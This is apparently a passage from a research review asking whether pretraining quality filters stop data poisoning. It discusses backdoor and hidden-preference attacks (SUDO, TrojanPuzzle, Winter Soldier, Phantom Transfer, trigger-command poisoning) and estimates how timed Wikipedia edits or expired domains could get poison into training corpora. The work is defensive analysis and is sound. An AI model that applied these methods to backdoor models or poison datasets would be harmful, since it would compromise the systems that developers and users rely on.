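Poison Fountain has no exact clean counterpart, so the effects of genre and error are hard to separate. Three published attacks avoid this problem because each poisoned document was made from an original. The CISPA team ran both versions through the same filters.

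The first attack adds a rare word to film reviews so that a classifier misjudges them. The second, TrojanPuzzle, makes a code-completion model suggest insecure code. The third, SUDO, poisons the examples of good and bad answers used in safety training, so that a trigger makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage-point change in survival when a poisoned version replaced the clean one.

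| Attack | Pairs | Individual filters in sequence | Whole pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 445 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

Pass rates for poisoned and clean text differed by at most 6.4 points, and the poisoned text sometimes passed more often. SUDO replaces a chatbot's brief refusals with longer, fluent, harmful answers, which are more likely to pass rules about length. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the harmful answers 0.93 and the refusals 0.95. The rare word in the film reviews lowered their pass rate by 3.4 points, entirely because of the perplexity filter, which the public pipelines leave out.

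This is the right kind of comparison, but the attacks don't suit it well. Their designers aimed them at later stages of training or at other kinds of model, and did not write them as web pages. Film reviews of a sentence or so would mostly fail a pipeline's length rules with or without the trigger word, in which case a difference of zero doesn't show whether the filters can detect the trigger. The SUDO result is more informative, since filters sensitive to harmful content should have favoured the refusals.

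### Optimised poison that a classifier caught

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for quality filters as a defence. Its method is meant to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody trained a model on that dataset. It teaches the model a secret answer to a secret prompt, neither of which appears in the training data.

The researchers calculate a trained model's gradient on the secret pair, which is the direction in which training on that pair would push the model's weights. They then adjust the tokens of a poisoned document until training on it would push the weights in nearly the same direction. A new model trained on enough of these documents learns the secret indirectly. With poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model ranked the secret answers so highly that the probability of a clean model doing as well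 was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

The optimisation does not account for grammar, so the documents are strings of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an NVIDIA quality classifier on them, and it marked every one as low quality, so discarding low-quality text would have removed the entire attack. No other quality classifier discussed here caught every document in a working attack.

But the researchers didn't try to disguise the poison, and they expect that further work could make it less conspicuous. They also don't report how much clean text the classifier would have marked as low quality. In their training experiments, they added the poison to finished datasets of FineWeb-Edu and synthetic text, so it didn't have to pass a filter to have its effect.

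They suggest a perplexity filter as a second defence and report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison. That would be low even for good prose, so the figure is probably the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The perplexity itself would then be about 5,400, which would make the poison very easy to spot.

The paper does not explain how NVIDIA trained the classifier, and the result may not carry over to filters like DCLM's. NVIDIA's classifier is a neural network that processes words in order. DCLM's mostly ignores order and accepted nine tenths of Iocaine's word strings, so it might accept some of this gibberish too. Nobody has tested this, though it would take little effort.

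### Poison written by language models

Language models can write poison that has none of these faults. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 everyday requests concisely. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. A second model, which knew about the attack, then checked each remaining answer three times and removed any in which it detected affection for the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, such as "59°" for a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

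Models fine-tuned on these answers still picked up the preference, even when a different company had made the model that wrote the data. The team then tried to filter out the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target when asked 50 questions about its favourite country, president, leader or religion. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
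|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The classifier learned from 2,000 clean answers and 2,000 poisoned ones for each of the four targets, all produced in the same way as the data it had to filter. No real developer would have such training data. Even so, it identified the right source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it removed the preference for Stalin but did not change the one for the United Kingdom. A quality classifier is trained without labelled poison, so it has much less information for detecting poisoned text.

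Paraphrasing cut three of the four preferences in this model by at least half, although the fourth rose. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal, which seems too pessimistic about paraphrasing. With 50 questions and mostly single training runs, differences of about 10 points could easily be noise.

The filters based on word frequencies and on a language model's judgment caught every example of a cruder backdoor that used an odd trigger word. On Phantom Transfer, they caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, roughly the share of clean answers they removed by mistake.

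This attack would be much harder to carry out through the web. Every answer in the main datasets was poisoned, and a separate test found that the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. If the same holds in pretraining, the rest of the crawl would dilute the poison until it had no effect. The study is strong evidence that a filter can fail to recognise poison in text that looks normal, but it did not test a pretraining quality filter and is only weak evidence that this particular poison threatens pretraining.

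Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining with documents that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on 10,000 technical topics in dozens of styles, such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages. In one design, each document was a chat in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command. In the other, each document stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine fix. The prose documents worked far better. With the file-path trigger, they succeeded on over 90% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the chats. A filter that searched only for planted chat transcripts would therefore have missed the more effective design.

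However, no filter scored either kind of document, because the researchers added them to FineWeb after its developers had filtered it. They argue that the poison would be hard to remove because there is little of it and its style is ordinary, which is plausible but untested.

Much of this poison is also technical writing, so the Poison Fountain measurements allow a rough guess at how much would survive filtering. If it passed FineWeb's pipeline at the 1.6% rate of Poison Fountain's documentation, about 8,000 of the half a million documents would remain. In a single run with the rare-string trigger, even 50,000 documents produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts, far below the rate at the full dose. A formatting rule not designed to detect backdoors might therefore have weakened the attack considerably. This guess could be far too optimistic, because forum answers contain more prose than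 manuals do, and Poison Fountain's news-style text seems to have survived about 40 times as often as its documentation. Hu and colleagues also tested the lower doses only with the rare string, not with the much more effective file paths.

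## When the reference corpus is itself open to editing

In all of these experiments, researchers sent altered pages through a filter but trusted the examples of good text in its reference corpus and left them unchanged. Semi-verified learning requires somebody to have checked those examples, whereas filter developers have mostly relied on whoever edited, published or voted for the text. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so an attacker could try to change the reference corpus instead of imitating it.

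### Edits that last long enough to be copied

Developers who want Wikipedia's text usually download a dump, a snapshot that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. If an article contains a false claim when the foundation copies it, the claim stays in that dump even if editors remove it from the article a minute later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how many articles an attacker could alter this way.

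At the time, the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each copy took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within 30 minutes. Wikimedia does not publish the exact time of each copy, which added about another half hour of uncertainty.

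They then measured how long bad edits last by searching 18 months of edits, from January 2021 to June 2022, for the comments that editors typically leave when they undo a change. Editors undid half of the changes they reverted within five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour and 10% more than a day.

An attempt fails if the edit is made after the article is copied into the dump, or if editors undo it before then. Using cautious assumptions about both, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited every article once could get 6.5% of the edits into the dump. They made no edits, for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that blocks and rate limits would probably keep anyone from reaching that share. But an attacker needs far fewer poisoned articles than that. At a success rate of 6.5%, about 3,850 edits would leave 250 poisoned articles in the dump, enough for the simple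 backdoor in Souly's experiments, but editors would probably notice thousands of bad edits in one day.

The measured times leave out edits that nobody undid, which are the most useful to an attacker. They also include honest edits that another editor disliked, which may last longer than vandalism. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the data indicate.

Many smaller Wikipedia editions were easier targets, because copying them took less time and the schedule was more predictable. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The share of edits that could reach the dump ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones.

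### Changes to the dumps since 2023

One of the two defences Carlini and colleagues proposed was for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place throughout. Since the average bad edit lasts 2.5 hours, spreading the process over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. The 10.5% left exposed is not comparable with the original 6.5%, because the 6.5% is a lower bound based on cautious assumptions, while the 10.5% assumes an average reversion time.

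Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the vandalism in the dump by a factor of five. The researchers concede that this would not remove changes that look valid to a human reader.

Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but whether it adopted either defence is unclear. In January 2026 it stopped producing the mid-month dump and released a new export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task in its engineers' public tracker. Dropping the mid-month dump halves the number of snapshots an attacker could target each year. The older file of current articles, which many people still use, remains available. Neither a random order nor a review period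 appears in the task.

A design note on Wikimedia Phabricator also describes building the new system's export from a stream of edits and comparing it with the site's database to find missing or mismatched revisions. The files come with SHA-256 checksums, which let a developer confirm that a download matches the published file (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). Both checks help ensure that the copy matches Wikipedia, including any vandalism on it.

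Developers don't have to wait for Wikimedia, however, because the full-history export contains earlier versions of each article. They could use the version from a week before the dump if no later edit had undone it.

Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, also supplies information that could help. According to its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, each version of an article comes with an estimated probability that editors will undo it. A developer can also leave out articles less than 90 days old that no experienced editor has reviewed. One of the service's published examples suggests that the probability is a rough guide. An edit to the 2024 Summer Olympics article was given a 72% risk of reversal, even though the user had made 1,632 edits and the comment describes simplifying a table cell.

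Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* cautions that these signals are not judgments about accuracy. Wikipedia's standard is "verifiability, not truth", which means readers must be able to see where a claim comes from. A false claim with a plausible source may therefore stay on the site for a long time.

### Patient editors and machine-written articles

An attacker who makes small, sourced changes over several months doesn't need to predict when the foundation will copy an article. Little research has tested how well Wikipedia withstands organised editing of this kind. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, note that few studies have examined how its volunteers respond during politically sensitive periods. They studied changes to US politicians' pages around the 2024 election and annotated more than 1,700 edits by hand.

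Many articles also get little attention. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that more than half never improve in quality after their creation. It also reports that programs generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality in Egyptian Arabic. These programs mostly predate chatbots, and nothing suggests that their owners meant to poison anything. But a filter that used such an edition as its reference corpus would learn to rate formulaic stubs as good writing.

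Chatbots have added to this in English. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that over 5% of new articles contain passages that AI probably wrote, which are often lower in quality or biased. New articles are a small part of Wikipedia, so the AI-written share of all its text is presumably much lower.

### Who writes and checks the other corpora

Anyone with an account can write the kind of Reddit answer that DCLM treats as good text, and other users' votes are the main check. Voters often wanted to learn about the subject, so they may judge an explanation's clarity well but its accuracy poorly. A few friends or fake accounts could also supply the minimum score of 5 that DCLM requires. GPT-3's WebText had a similar weakness, since it accepted web pages linked from posts with as few as three upvotes, and a page's owner could change it after people had voted.

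Some people use chatbots to write on Reddit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier study that ran a detector on 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that AI had written about 2.5% of them. That study covered Reddit generally and not the forum that DCLM used.

Outsiders can't edit a published instruction dataset such as OpenHermes, which makes it harder to attack than Wikipedia. Its contents depend on the people who assembled it and the language models that wrote most of the answers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that developers filter instruction data heavily and sometimes verify it by hand, which is impossible for an entire web crawl. However, a model that writes the answers can pass on a hidden preference through them, as in experiments by Draganov and colleagues. This risk matters mainly when a developer trains a chatbot on the answers, because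 a classifier that counts words and word pairs would probably learn little about the preference.

Books are probably the hardest of these sources to corrupt after publication. Traditional publishers employ editors, and nobody can change a copy that a developer has already downloaded. But self-published books may have had no editor, and OpenAI did not publish a list of the books it used for GPT-3.

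Meta used the pages that Wikipedia cites as a reference corpus for LLaMA, and the owners of those websites control the text. The Wikipedia editor who cited a page may have checked only the relevant claim and not the rest of the page, which might include readers' comments. The page may also change after the editor has read it, or its domain may expire and pass to a new owner. Carlini and colleagues studied expired domains in ten image datasets, which listed web addresses instead of storing the images. For $1,000, they could have bought expired domains hosting between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. They did not examine Wikipedia's citations, but links there also go out of date.

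Citations can also be circular. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes cases from 2009 or earlier in which news organisations repeated fabrications from Wikipedia, and the claims later returned to Wikipedia, citing the news reports as sources. Meta's method would have counted those reports as good examples.

### Poison in the classifier's examples

If a developer also trains on the reference corpus, any poison in it reaches the model without passing through the quality filter. Many models were exposed to this risk because they trained on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of The Pile. Wikimedia Enterprise suggests that developers repeat Wikipedia several times in training, which would also repeat any poison. Wikipedia is a small share of Dolma 3 but still contributes nearly 7 million documents, and successful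 edits to 6.5% of them would poison more than 400,000.

DCLM-Baseline contains only crawled web pages, so poison in its reference corpus would have to act through the classifier. An attacker would want the classifier to learn that some phrase is a sign of quality, so that pages containing it score higher.

This might achieve little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a classifier has 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples, and a two-word phrase appears in 50 of the positives and none of the negatives. Adding one to each count, a standard way to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 51 to 1. The natural logarithm of 51 is about 3.9, which is strong evidence from a single phrase. But the phrase is only one of about 1,000 words and word pairs on a 500-word page. If the classifier averages the logarithms, the phrase raises the average by about 0.004, which raises a page's score from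 0.500 to 0.501.

DCLM's classifier learns its weights by trial and error instead of calculating them from counts, so the phrase could end up with a larger weight. Even a weight ten times as large would raise the score only to 0.51. DSIR would be even less sensitive to the phrase because the phrase would share a bucket with thousands of other entries.

A filter that adds up its weights, as GPT-3's did, has no such protection. If an invented word had a weight of 3.9, one occurrence would raise a page's score from 0.5 to 0.98 and its chance of being kept from 2.6% to 84%. This is probably close to the worst case, because the word would share its bucket with others, and training may give such a rare word a smaller weight.

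The averaging argument doesn't apply to neural classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's either. A neural network can learn to react strongly to one phrase regardless of the surrounding text, and a small number of poisoned examples might be enough to teach it to do so, as it was for the language models in Souly's experiments. But Llama 3 scored the examples used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier, so an attacker would also have to write pages that Llama 3 rated highly.

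No one seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that poisoned a quality classifier's training set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages, and Bouaziz and colleagues scored optimised gibberish, but both groups left the classifiers' training data intact. Testing the averaging argument would take little compute or effort, since a fastText classifier trains quickly and DCLM's recipe is public.

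The closest evidence comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models. Its developers hid benchmark questions among ordinary documents and scored everything with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a model about 20 times as likely to encounter them in training. This is probably because half of DCLM's positive examples are instructions with answers, which look much like test questions. The developers conclude that how a classifier's training data is built can strongly affect how many leaked test questions get through. But the probable cause here was the genre of a large part of the reference corpus, which an attacker who controls 50 documents out of 200,000 can't change.

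### Cleaner than the web, and small enough to check

Moderated sources are still probably much cleaner than the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. The figure for new Wikipedia articles was just over 5%, but the two are not directly comparable because they come from different years and detection methods. AI-generated text is also not necessarily false or malicious. But editors undo half of the bad edits they find on Wikipedia within five minutes, while other websites generally have no outside editors to correct them.

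Moderation also limits how many attempts an attacker can make. Graf and colleagues estimate that a malicious comment on a page that accepts comments has about a 3.9% chance of surviving extraction and Dolma 3's filters. A well-timed Wikipedia edit had a 6.5% chance of entering a dump. But an attacker can spread comments over thousands of unconnected sites, while Wikipedia's administrators can block an account site-wide. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold*, Wikipedia's edit filters can also use an edit's predicted risk of being reverted to stop it before it appears, although this does not work for new articles.

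A developer could go further and check a random sample of the reference corpus by hand. If 300 documents contained no poison, the developer could be 95% confident that poison made up less than 1% of the corpus. That would rule out large-scale problems, such as a flood of machine-written articles or advertisements. But the sample would probably miss a small attack. It would have only a 7% chance of including any of the 50 documents in the earlier example, and the developer would need to read nearly 12,000 documents to have a 95% chance.

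Even reading every example is feasible for a corpus of this size. At one minute each, 200,000 examples would take one person about 83 working weeks, or a team of ten about two months. At that pace, reviewers could notice an advertisement but often wouldn't have time to check a fact.

Checking web pages might be more useful than checking more of the reference corpus, since even a fully verified sample of Wikipedia would not represent the rest of the web. If fact-checkers examined 300 random pages that a filter had accepted and 300 that it had rejected, they could usually detect a difference of about eight percentage points in the share with serious errors, assuming that share is around 10%. The developer would then know whether the filter favours accurate pages, but a sample that small could not reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions.
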